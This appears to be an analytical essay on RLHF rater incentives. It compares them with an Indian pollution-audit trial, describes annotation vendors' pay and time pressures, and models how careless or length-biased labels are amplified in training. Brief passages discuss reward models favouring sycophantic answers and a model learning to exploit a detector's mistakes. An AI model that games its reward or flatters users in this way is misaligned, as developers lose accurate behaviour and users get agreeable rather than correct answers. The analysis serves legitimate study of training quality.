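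Their cost estimates suggest that the higher fee could not have been enough by itself. The fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have had to spend about 26,000 more to do the job properly. That auditor would have been 5,000 rupees worse off after becoming honest, but 21,000 better off if they kept inventing readings. Something else must have mattered in year 1, most likely the fear of losing future work if the checks exposed false readings.

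The accuracy bonus was introduced a year after the other changes, so reports from before and after it can be compared. During year 1, reported pollution fell at plants on the new terms. At the start of year 2, it rose sharply, by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants on the old terms. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus made reports more accurate.

The timing is consistent with the bonus causing the jump, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus. They also reallocated auditors at the start of the year, which could account for part of the jump. They could measure the jump only in reported pollution, because they had no year 1 re-measurements from plants on the old terms for comparison.

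The size of the bonus is another reason for caution. The top rate was 17,500 rupees above the bottom one, less than the 26,000 an auditor could save by measuring nothing. The bonus would have deterred an auditor tempted to skip the whole job only if combined with the threat of losing the contract. It could still have been enough to get an auditor who was already taking most of the samples to take the rest.

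Checks may also improve accuracy without any bonus. When the engineers began visiting plants audited on the old terms, audit firms that had recently had a client re-measured reported more accurately at those plants. The visits did not affect anyone's pay, but the auditors may not have known that. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

### What Gujarat adopted

The Pollution Control Board approved the reform in 2012 but needed the court's permission. It introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked. 3ie reports that by 2019 on-site re-measurement had not begun, and officials were reviewing the written reports instead.

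That is a serious omission if the parts depend on each other, as Duflo and colleagues argue. 3ie records which rules the board adopted but gives no new measurements of how accurate the reports are, so the trial's results may not hold for the current scheme. The evidence for the full package covers only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers who check the auditors could eventually start colluding with them.

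Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme but made no changes. India's national rules of August 2025 require random assignment of auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that a government officer's report overrides the auditor's if the two conflict. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees and repeat audits.

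A later trial in Surat used sensors that send live particulate readings to the regulator. J-PAL reports that factories in a new market for emission permits polluted 20 to 30% less than factories under the usual rules. All the factories already had sensors, so the trial tested the market and did not replicate the audit trial.

### From auditors to raters

Applying the trial to RLHF is an inference, and the biggest difficulty is that raters already work under part of the reform. A model doesn't choose or pay its raters, and a rater can't attract more work from models by being lenient. If most of the improvement in Gujarat came from ending the plants' power to hire their auditors, developers have little to gain from the same change. Re-checking, pay for accuracy and a fee that covers careful work would be new to some raters, but for these the trial offers only the weaker evidence about timing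 and costs.

Re-checking also works better for pollution readings than for some ratings of AI answers. An engineer can return ten days later with the same kind of instrument and compare the new reading with the auditor's. A second rater could check the ibuprofen answers in a similar way, but could only add another opinion on a question of tone. A bonus for matching that opinion would penalise careful raters who disagreed with it.

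Under the old terms the plant paid the auditor, whereas a model can only benefit a rater by producing output that is easier to judge. The missing very low readings suggest that some auditors wrote down a convenient number simply to avoid the cost of measuring. A rater who approves an answer without checking it saves effort in a similar way. But the auditors who did this saved thousands of rupees per audit, while a rater saves minutes, and the trial does not show how common the practice was among auditors.

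AI models also respond to supervision differently than the plants did. Plants received a letter about the new terms and could weigh the cost of cleaning up against the likely penalty, and most of those slightly over the limit seem to have done nothing. In RLHF, the developer trains the model directly on the labels, without needing a regulator to act on them. Changes in how raters report should therefore affect the model's behaviour more reliably than changes in auditing affected the plants, whether the new labels are better or worse.

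## Annotation companies between AI developers and raters

Raters of AI outputs often work for a vendor rather than directly for the developer, which adds a fourth tier to the hierarchy. The vendor sets many of the raters' terms itself, whereas researchers designed the terms for the auditors in Gujarat with the regulator's needs in mind.

| Tier | Google's AI products | Expert marketplaces |
|---|---|---|
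| Developer | Google | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others |
| Vendor | GlobalLogic, often with a staffing agency below it | Mercor, Outlier (run by Scale AI), DataAnnotation (run by Surge AI) |
| Rater | Employee of GlobalLogic or of an agency | Usually an independent contractor |
| Model | Gemini and other products | The client's model |

A vendor earns money on the labels its client accepts and pays raters from that income. It therefore has reason to deliver many labels on time, pass the client's audit and keep wages low. Accurate labels help with the audit, but they take longer and cost more. A vendor's interest in accuracy beyond the audit depends on whether the client would notice the difference.

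### Raters of Google products

Google has long paid people to score search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of contract raters for Search at about 16,000. The workforce for Google's AI products is newer and harder to count. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) quotes a union organiser's estimate of up to 12,000 people at seven to ten contractors. One of these contractors, Hitachi's subsidiary GlobalLogic, had about 1,800 raters on Google products in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, after layoffs.

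The fullest account of the work is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity (2025). The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer, and the union was campaigning at GlobalLogic at the time. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and included content moderators and writers as well as raters. Some figures are also inconsistent, with independent contractors making up 23% of the sample in one passage and 19% in another. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to raters in general, but the interviews describe particular terms of work in useful detail.

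GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to union records. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* puts average hourly pay at $17.47 for generalist raters and $21.85 for "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or doctorate but do much the same work. These averages come from a survey run by employees and do not separate direct employees from agency workers. Fraizer reports that agency workers earned only about two thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agency took its cut.

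Each task usually comes with an "average estimated time". In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet such times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. A GlobalLogic contractor who checked facts all day had five minutes per task. A rater at Telus, another vendor for Google, said he had five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, and that if he took ten minutes, he would be paid for five. At the $14 an hour that some Telus raters reported, he would then earn $7 an hour for that task.

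Another contractor recalled a manager telling raters to bring their times down or lose their jobs, because the project was not yet secure. AWU-CWA and TechEquity interpret this as a sign that vendors compete on speed for Google's contracts. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and union member, said that managers wanted so many data points that they told raters to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research.

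GlobalLogic expects some raters to reach 97% accuracy. One of these raters, in Texas, said the guidance documents did not cover the range of AI responses she had to rate. A Telus rater said his employer scored him each week on quality-control tasks but trained him only for ordinary ones. Only 14% of all survey respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear.

GlobalLogic also has editors and reviewers, but the union warned in its letter that employees were turning these posts down because they brought little or no extra money. In the employees' survey, 70% of those promoted got no raise. Fraizer adds that the company planned to have low-level team leaders oversee performance reviews. These accounts describe no check on the reviewers. Google told Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, that it audits suppliers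 against its code of conduct, but those audits concern how suppliers behave, not whether labels are right.

GlobalLogic's raters know that Google is the client but know much less about how long its contract will last. One agency worker said nobody would tell her what the company used its metrics for. Raters may also have trouble learning from each other. In February 2025 the union filed a federal complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had banned talk about pay in its online forums and fired a task lead, Ricardo Levario, for raising the subject. Fraizer later reported that the company had forbidden content moderators to ask each other too many questions. A moderator unsure about a case would have to guess or interrupt a manager.

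GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions. This is legally contested. In January 2025 the US labour board ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified the ruling in April.

One documented change to the rating instructions seems to have come from Google, not from the vendor, GlobalLogic. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise it needed, such as coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, Google told GlobalLogic in December 2024 to stop allowing this. Raters were instead to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. A Google spokesperson responded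 that this need not affect accuracy, because raters can still give useful feedback on things like formatting.

### Mercor and other expert marketplaces

Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists and places them on projects for AI developers. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A video editor could earn up to $45 an hour, a poet up to $150 and a dermatologist up to $250.

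According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day by August 2026. That is about $133 per contractor per day, or about $1.46 billion a year in total. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that Mercor's gross revenue was running at roughly $2 billion a year in June. The two figures are from different months, but they suggest that contractors receive a little under three quarters of what clients pay. On these numbers, if Mercor cut contractors' pay by 10% without changing its prices, the amount it keeps would rise by about 27%.

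Some contractors accuse Mercor of making such a cut. In a Forbes report posted on Dailymotion, contractors described the abrupt end of a project, codenamed Musen, in which they reviewed short videos from Meta's platforms. They alleged that within hours Mercor offered to rehire them at a lower hourly rate. Forbes spoke to five of the thousands of people on the project.

Mercor uses an AI system to interview applicants and claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. Successful applicants must install time-tracking software. The company told the Journal that this confirms billable hours and discourages people from handing the work to an AI model. Mercor's help page names a tracking program, Insightful, and mentions a seven-day hold on the first payment. Contractors vary in how much they learn about the client. A lawyer who worked for Mercor knew that one of her projects was for OpenAI, whereas an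 academic received a contract that did not name the client. The academic read the contract as granting the client rights to her existing papers, which Mercor disputes, and an AI assistant told her that she could not amend it.

Bianet also interviewed an anonymous communications expert, whom it called Victoria, hired by an unnamed marketplace for a leading AI lab's project. She said that soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time per task, and contractors got no pay for assignments that ran over. By her account, the number of people on the project tripled at the same time, and her work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. She said team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing guidelines, and contractors worried that they would lose access after one badly rated task. Victoria suspected that the project was deliberately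 overstaffed so that no task sat idle.

Former Outlier contractors told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about similar rules. On some projects, the average task was supposed to take five minutes, even when it involved reading and grading an essay. On others, a task expired after an hour and paid nothing if the contractor had not finished. On one project, contractors had two hours to make an AI model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed.

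Outlier's reviewers did not always have the right expertise to score the work. One contractor with a background in business said that a reviewer without one had marked down his work. He could appeal, but managers often told people to raise their average by doing more tasks instead. Handling an appeal takes the vendor's staff time and produces no new label to bill. The client, however, has good reason to listen to an expert who has found an error in a review.

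Several disputes have reached the courts. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassifying workers and not paying them for queue time. Surge AI faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification. Neither the settlement nor the claims prove that the allegations are true. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April, after a breach that allegedly exposed interview recordings and screenshots of contractors' computers. Plaintiffs also alleged that Mercor shared its monitoring data with clients. Mercor said it strongly disputes these "speculative claims".

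A vendor's managers may have interests that differ from the company's. Former staff told Gazetteer SF (*New troubles at Mercor*) that Mercor had been slow to pay account managers' bonuses and had used the bonuses as leverage. One manager on an OpenAI project allegedly lost his job the day before a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars was due. Mercor's spokesperson replied that the company bases employment decisions on performance and business needs, and that tying bonuses to individual performance is standard practice.

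In another case, Mercor's leaders accused an employee who ran a project for Anthropic of embezzling money by sending large "bonus payments" to his father and brother. But a former colleague said the project needed advanced computer science, and the father was the expert who did most of it. The colleague also said that paying contractors informally was an open secret because Mercor had no system for daily payments. Mercor said its founders had not known, and the accused man declined to comment. If the colleague is right, most of the project's expert data came from one person, whose habits of judgement no other rater would have balanced out.

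### What a vendor gains by keeping quiet

Suppose a vendor is about to deliver 10,000 labels and can see from its time logs that raters guessed on 1,500 of them, or 15%. All the other labels are right. The vendor could have careful raters redo the guesses for $1.20 each, or $1,800 in total. Half of the guesses are right by luck, so 750 labels, or 7.5%, are wrong. The client accepts any batch with up to 10% wrong labels. The vendor can therefore deliver the batch as it is, say nothing and save $1,800. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

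A stricter client gets fewer guesses, but it still gets some. If the client tolerates an error rate of 5%, the vendor has to remove 250 wrong labels, which it does by redoing 500 guesses for $600. It still delivers 1,000 guesses. At a tolerance of 2%, it redoes 1,100 guesses for $1,320 and delivers 400. At 10%, it could add another 500 guesses and stay within the tolerance. The share of guesses that a client receives can be as high as twice the share of errors it tolerates.

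The vendor could also tell the client which labels are guesses. If the client pays $2 per label and refuses to pay for guesses, disclosing them costs the vendor $3,000, which is more than redoing them would cost. Disclosure is the more expensive option whenever the price of a label exceeds the cost of redoing it, and the vendor normally needs that margin to make money. The client could encourage disclosure by paying for admitted guesses, but that would also encourage more guessing. A vendor that never looks at its time logs avoids the problem because it doesn't know which labels are guesses.

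So far we have assumed that the client knows the exact error rate. In practice it would have to check a sample, which might by chance have a higher error rate than the whole batch. Suppose the client inspects 100 random labels and rejects the batch if more than ten are wrong. The table gives the vendor's expected cost for three choices, depending on how much it would lose from a rejection.

| Vendor's choice | Wrong labels | Chance of rejection | Rejection costs $3,000 | Rejection costs $50,000 | Rejection costs $200,000 |
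|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo nothing | 7.5% | 13% | **$390** | $6,500 | $25,900 |
| Redo 500 guesses | 5% | 1.1% | $630 | **$1,200** | $2,900 |
| Redo all 1,500 | 0% | 0% | $1,800 | $1,800 | **$1,800** |

The cheapest choice in each column is in bold. A loss of $3,000 might mean some late corrections and an awkward phone call. A loss of $50,000 could be the 10% profit a vendor expected from a follow-up contract of $500,000, a size Lambert calls smallish. That vendor repairs part of the batch and keeps quiet about the rest. Only a vendor with a great deal of future business at stake redoes everything.

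Clients do sometimes suspend work with a vendor, as Meta did with Mercor after the data breach, but mediocre labels don't become public the way that breach did. In Lambert's example, the developer also expects to discard many of the early labels in a contract, so a vendor may not lose much by having a few rejected.

Another weakness of the audit is that it ignores the direction of errors. Suppose the hurried raters had always picked the longer answer instead of flipping coins, and that length is unrelated to quality. Half of their 1,500 labels would still be wrong, and the batch would pass with the same 7.5% error rate. But the longer answer would win 57.5% of all comparisons instead of 50%, the kind of bias that training amplifies. The vendor has no reason to find out which kind of careless label it is selling, since both cost it the same.

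### When a go-between helps the developer

Developers still have good reasons to use vendors. At an acceptance rate of 1% to 2%, a developer doing its own screening would have to interview 50 to 100 people for each expert it took on, and every other developer would have to do the same. A marketplace can screen people once and offer those who pass to many clients. This only helps if the marketplace screens for the right thing. PhD holders who failed Mercor's interview have complained online that they see no pattern in who gets accepted, although rejected applicants are not well placed to judge that.

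A vendor also knows things that no contract with the developer could cover in advance, such as which instructions confuse raters, who is good at medical questions and who has started to rush. Letting the vendor assign tasks and set pay leaves those decisions to the party with that information. In the economic model from Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' paper on soft reports, the owner can do as well by letting the supervisor write the worker's contract as by writing it directly. But the supervisor's own pay has to make good decisions profitable, and a developer can base the vendor's pay only on the audit.

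The best argument for using a vendor may be that it can bear the risk of penalties for bad labels better than individual raters can. If 7.5% of labels are wrong, an audit of ten labels from one rater typically misses the true rate by about 8 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself. An audit of 100 labels from the vendor's whole batch typically misses by less than 3. A penalty for bad labels is therefore much fairer to a company than to an individual. A large company can also survive an unlucky audit, while a rater earning $15 an hour may be left unable to pay rent. In Tirole's terms, the vendor is close to the risk-neutral supervisor who can be given strong incentives cheaply. The developer could hold the vendor responsible for accuracy, and the vendor could pay its raters steadily for careful work.

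Accounts from raters suggest that vendors often pass risk down to them instead of absorbing it. When a task at Outlier took too long, the contractor lost the pay for that hour. In the survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for such time. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, and 88% of those suspended received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier contractor waited three months before a manager intervened, and concluded that an automated system had flagged the account by mistake. If these reports are typical, raters bear most of the risk, even though developers pay vendors that could absorb it.

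A go-between can also make it more expensive to reward careful work. In the earlier calculation, a rater needed a bonus of $8 per documented error to make checking worthwhile. If a vendor keeps a quarter of what the developer pays, the developer has to offer $10.67 for the rater to get $8. If a staffing agency then keeps a third of the rest, the developer has to offer $16. A developer that values a caught error at $12 would pay for the check directly or through the vendor alone, but not through both the vendor and the agency. The shares are rough guesses based on Mercor and on GlobalLogic's agencies, and a vendor doesn't have to pass on any of the bonus if it can find a cheaper way to earn it.

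Bad news also has to pass through both the rater and the vendor to reach the developer. A rater who admits to not understanding a prompt may lose work, and a vendor that admits to having many such raters may lose the client. If raters admit it half the time and the vendor passes on half of those admissions, the developer learns of one case in four.

The vendors are not solely responsible for these problems. Google reportedly stopped GlobalLogic's raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise, and according to Victoria, the AI lab cut the time per task. In both cases the vendor seems to have done what its client wanted. A developer that hired raters directly and gave them the same five minutes would have much the same problem.

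### From working conditions to a trained model

This reporting documents what raters gain or lose by working in a certain way, and sometimes what they say they did as a result. Almost none of it examines what happens once the labels reach a model, and it does not trace any feature of a released model to a pay rule.

Google told Engadget that raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, taken together, they help measure how well its systems work. If this is right, hurried ratings would mislead Google about Gemini, but they would change Gemini only through what engineers decided to do about the results. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, however, list RLHF among the kinds of work that data workers do. These accounts could both be true, since vendors sell many kinds of rating, so outsiders cannot assume that a particular rater's labels went into a reward model.

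The effect of the rule against skipping prompts depends on how the developer uses the ratings. A rater who can't code might have to compare two programming answers, one correct and one wrong but neatly laid out. Following the instructions, the rater would mark the second as better formatted and add a note about not knowing the subject. That rating is accurate if the developer uses it only as a score for formatting, but if the developer turns it into an overall preference and drops the note, it rewards neat code that doesn't work. Google's reply is consistent with the harmless use, but the published instructions don't show which one Google follows.

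Time pressure can also work against the model. The Outlier contractors who had two hours to make a model misbehave were paid only if it failed. This gave them a reason to report doubtful failures, such as by calling a blunt but accurate answer harmful. Training on such reports could make a model more timid. This is an inference from the pay rule, and the contractor who described the rule did not mention any false reports.

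Many raters also work more carefully than their terms encourage. A rater for one of GlobalLogic's agencies told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had recognised as false a response recommending ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. A rater without medical knowledge who had five minutes and could not skip the task could easily have approved it, but the survey does not measure how often that happens.

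Projects like Victoria's would offer a way to find out, because the client bought labels both before and after it cut the time per task. The client could have experts review both sets of comparisons without a time limit and count the errors. It could also train a reward model on each set and see whether the one trained on the later labels gives higher scores to longer or more confident answers. The workforce also tripled, so the client would have to limit the analysis to raters who worked on the project throughout.

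## Bonuses for passing hidden checks

A developer that can't watch its raters can pay a bonus to those who get enough hidden check items right. In two 2025 papers, Shang Liu, Hanzhao Wang and their co-authors worked out how well such bonuses should perform, and tried one on paid raters. Their two-party models cover how much carelessness a bonus removes, but not how the rest affects what an AI model learns.

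### How careful to be

In the model of Liu and colleagues, the rater responds to a contract by choosing a level of care $\eta$, the share of comparisons to judge properly, and flips a coin on the rest. If careful raters would prefer answer A with probability $p$, this rater picks A with probability

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

Care takes effort, written $E(\eta)$, which rises faster at higher levels of care, so going from 95% to 96% adds more effort than going from 50% to 51%. The rater weighs the value of the pay against this effort, and is also risk-averse, like the supervisor in Tirole's model whose uncertain wage cost the owner money.

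If the company could see $\eta$, it would specify the level of $\eta$ it wanted and pay a flat wage just high enough for the rater to accept. Economists call this the first-best. The company's shortfall is how much worse off it is than in the first-best.

In practice the company sees only the results on $n$ checked items. If the right answer to each is certain, a rater is always right when careful and right half the time when guessing at random between two answers. A rater who is careful on a fraction $\eta$ of items therefore has an expected score of $(1+\eta)/2$. For example, a rater who is careful 60% of the time would score about 80%.

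### A bonus or proportional pay

One contract pays a base wage plus a fixed bonus if the score reaches a set bar. The other pays in proportion to the score, with no bar. Liu and colleagues prove how fast the shortfall shrinks under each as the number of checked items grows:

$$\text{bonus: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}\right) \qquad \text{proportional pay: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

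The symbol $\Theta$ means that for large $n$ the shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the expression, up to a constant. Setting each contract's shortfall at 100 items to 100% gives:

| Checked items | Shortfall with a bonus | Shortfall with proportional pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 44% | 25% |
| 1,600 | 20% | 6% |

No contract can beat the $1/n$ rate. But the formulas leave out the constants, so they don't show which contract is better for a company with only 20 check items.

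The shortfall arises because pay depends partly on luck, and a risk-averse rater wants compensation for that uncertainty. The company's loss is roughly proportional to the variance of the wage. Under proportional pay, one unlucky item changes the wage only slightly, and the luck averages out across items. A single unlucky item usually doesn't affect a bonus, but it can make a rater who is just at the bar lose all of it. If the rater is risk-neutral, the problem disappears and a single check item is enough, provided pay can vary as widely as the contract requires.

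*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by the same team with one more author, points out that proportional pay gives the company less control over how careful the rater will be. When the bonus depends on clearing a bar, the company knows roughly how much care to expect.

### Aiming just above the bar

Earlier theory was far more optimistic about bonuses. Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2023 that the shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of checks if the worker can choose among only a few levels of effort. Suppose a rater can choose only between being careful 30% of the time and 90% of the time. If the company sets the passing score between the two expected scores and checks enough items, a careful rater will almost always earn the bonus and a careless one almost never will.

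Real raters can be a little less careful, which is enough to remove the exponential rate. For example, suppose that labelling a batch with full care takes effort the rater values at $20, that partial care takes proportionally less, and that the bonus is $20 for a score of at least 75%. With 100 check items, the rater does best by being careful about 64% of the time. The expected score is then 82%, and the rater misses the bonus by chance in about 3% of batches.

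The company now hides 400 check items. A rater who stayed at 64% would miss the bonus about once in 5,400 batches. But a larger sample also lets the rater aim closer to the bar with little risk. Dropping to 59% saves the rater $1.00 of effort and reduces the expected bonus by only about 25 cents. Quadrupling the checks has therefore cut the risk of missing the bonus only from about 3% to 1.2% of batches. The company can raise the bar to restore the earlier level of care, but the rater will again settle slightly above it.

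More generally, the rater's margin above the bar shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, and the chance of missing the bonus shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. In the intermediate case of many closely spaced levels of effort, halving the gap between levels means the company needs about four times as many items to tell neighbouring levels apart, and the exponential advantage vanishes as the gap closes.

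This reasoning assumes that raters know the passing score and can estimate their own. That seems optimistic, since only 14% of respondents in the union survey of US data workers found the requirements for good standing completely clear. Raters who don't know the rules can't adjust their effort so precisely, though they can still gradually reduce it until someone complains.

### An expert's opinion or the rater's own

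Where no answer is certain, a company can ask an expert to label some of the same items. In Liu and colleagues' model, the chance that the rater agrees with the expert is

$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac12\right)$$

where $p_e$ is the chance that the expert prefers A. (Over many items, the company uses the average of $c$.) If careful raters and experts both prefer A 95% of the time, $c$ is 0.81, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert in about 90% of cases. If both prefer A only 60% of the time, $c$ is 0.04 and the careful rater agrees in 52%. A coin-flipper agrees in 50%. Telling 52% from 50% takes thousands of comparisons.

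Liu and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to four real preference datasets. For three of them, an inspector would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to judge care reliably, even if the inspector knew the true preference probabilities. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would need several hundred inspected every week. The company might as well have the experts do the rating, though their work would also need checking.

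Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency checks instead. The company shows the rater some comparisons twice and counts how often the two labels match. A careful rater's labels might match 95% of the time, while those of a rater who flips a coin match 50% of the time, however close the two answers are. The check costs only the extra labels. In most of their simulations, it brings the company closer to the ideal than expert checking does, especially when the comparisons are close.

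Two assumptions make the method look better. The first is that careful raters repeat their labels as reliably on close calls as on easy ones. This is doubtful if, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, people often answer without a settled opinion. The second is that a careless rater's two labels are independent coin flips.

### The experiment on Prolific

Checking raters against known answers avoids these difficulties if the company picks the right items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two criteria. The answer should be nearly certain, because on a 50-50 question the company can't tell a thoughtful choice from a guess. The item should also look like the ordinary ones, or raters will be careful only on the checks.

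To find such items, the team takes the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choices in the top tenth by confidence matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time. They suggest that a company have human experts filter the list and use between a few tens and a hundred items, since raters can game a small set.

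The researchers tested the second criterion with 90 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants online. Each participant chose the safer answer in nine pairs of answers to risky prompts. Two of the nine pairs were checks. Participants received a fixed payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both checks right. The researchers told them in the instructions that the bonus depended on a check that looked like the other questions.

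For 45 participants, the two checks were ordinary comparisons with an almost certain answer. The other 45 saw the same comparisons with an added line telling them which response to pick, a kind of attention check common in surveys. The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven comparisons, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
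|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking checks separated accurate from inaccurate raters better, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the two groups was about 4 points wider on these checks than on the others. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 5 points with so few people answering seven questions each.

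The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered one. It tests only whether the checks identify people who are accurate elsewhere.

The two criteria can also conflict. If every check item has an obvious answer and most ordinary items don't, raters can use that difference to spot the checks. A rater could skim each pair, answer properly when one response is clearly better, and guess on the rest.

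### Coin flips and rules of thumb

The theory assumes that a careless rater chooses at random. A careless rater might instead follow a rule of thumb that produces very different labels, such as picking the longer answer because length is visible at a glance.

Take a rater who is careful half the time, and a comparison in which careful raters prefer the better answer 80% of the time. With coin flips, the better answer wins

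$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

of the labels. The signal is weaker, and the gap in reward between the answers falls from about 1.39 to 0.62. But it still points the right way, and it always will as long as the rater is careful some of the time. Two equally good answers stay at 50-50, so no irrelevant feature earns a reward.

Now suppose the rater picks the longer answer 90% of the time when careless. If the two answers are equally good, the longer one wins

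$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$$

of the labels, and the shorter one 30%. A reward model that fits these labels scores the longer answer about 0.85 higher, purely for being longer.

When the answers differ in quality, the rule can help or hurt:

| Comparison | Always careful | Half careful, otherwise flips a coin | Half careful, otherwise picks the longer answer 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
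| Equally good: share for the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Better answer is longer: share for the better one | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Better answer is shorter: share for the better one | 80% | 65% | 45% |

In the last row, the worse answer wins. At this level of care, the shorter answer would win only if careful raters preferred it more than 90% of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that neural networks often cope well with random label errors, but not with errors in a consistent direction. Liu and colleagues cite studies that find noise above 20% in many preference datasets, but that figure doesn't show how much of the noise runs in a consistent direction. The 90% used here is only an illustration.

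### How training amplifies a rule of thumb

Shapira and colleagues prove an exact formula for how much training amplifies a feature that the reward favours. Let $g$ be any measurable feature of an output, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. In the ideal case, training changes the average of $g$ by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{Z}$$

The earlier formula, for features that an output either has or lacks, is a special case of this one, and $r$, $\lambda$ and $Z$ (the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$) mean the same in both. The covariance is over the outputs the model gave before training. If outputs with more of the feature tend to get higher rewards, the covariance is positive and training makes the feature more common.

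Suppose a model is equally likely to give a longer or a shorter answer of the same quality. If raters choose at random, both answers have the same reward, so the covariance is zero and the share of longer answers stays at 50%. If raters favour length, the reward gap is 0.85. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the longer answer has a weight of about 5.44 and the shorter one a weight of 1. The average weight is 3.22 and the covariance is 1.11, so the share of longer answers rises by 1.11/3.22, or about 34 percentage points, to 84%. With a weaker penalty, $\lambda$ = 0.2, the share rises to 99%.

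The effect on accuracy can be worse. Suppose the model is equally likely to give a short accurate answer or a long inaccurate one, and $\lambda$ is 0.2:

| Raters | Labels for the accurate answer | Accurate answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 80% | 99.9% |
| Half careful, otherwise flip a coin | 65% | 96% |
| Half careful, otherwise pick the longer answer 90% of the time | 45% | 27% |

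The raters in the last two rows are equally careful, and a contract based on $\eta$ would treat them the same. But coin flips lower the model's accuracy by about 4 points, while the rule of thumb makes the model wrong most of the time.

Making raters more careful reduces the bias towards longer answers but may not remove it. Liu and colleagues give 80% as an example of the level of care below which a company might impose a penalty, and 95% as a possible target. If two answers are equally good, raters who are careful 80% of the time and favour length when careless would give the longer one 58% of the labels. Training with $\lambda$ at 0.2 would then raise its share of the model's outputs to 83%. With raters at 95% care, the longer answer would still make up 60% of outputs.

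Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an output with the feature and one without it can create the gap, and the average log-odds in those comparisons matter more than the number of wins. A few lopsided losses for padded answers can therefore offset many narrow wins. For example, if longer answers get 55% of the labels in nine comparisons and 5% in a tenth, they win nine out of ten, but their average log-odds are slightly negative and the reward model scores length down a little.

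Raters who favour longer answers when careless can't reject a padded answer that strongly. If they are careful half the time, even the worst padded answer gets 45% of their labels. If they chose at random when careless, it could get as little as 25%.

The link from labels to behaviour requires a reward model that fits the labels well and, for the simple version, fairly gentle training. A mixture of careful and careless labels doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but Shapira and colleagues show that the tilt still carries through if it is large enough relative to the fitting error.

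Their experiments tested amplification on sycophancy rather than length. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the model wrote more answers per question, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The experiments do not show which raters or working conditions produced these differences in reward.

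A developer that knows the reward favors a feature, such as length, can correct this by subtracting a penalty. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the feature more common. In the example of two equally good answers, it is 0.85, the amount that length had added to the reward. This works for length because a program can count words. For a confident tone, the developer would need a detector, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

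### Checks that would catch a rule of thumb

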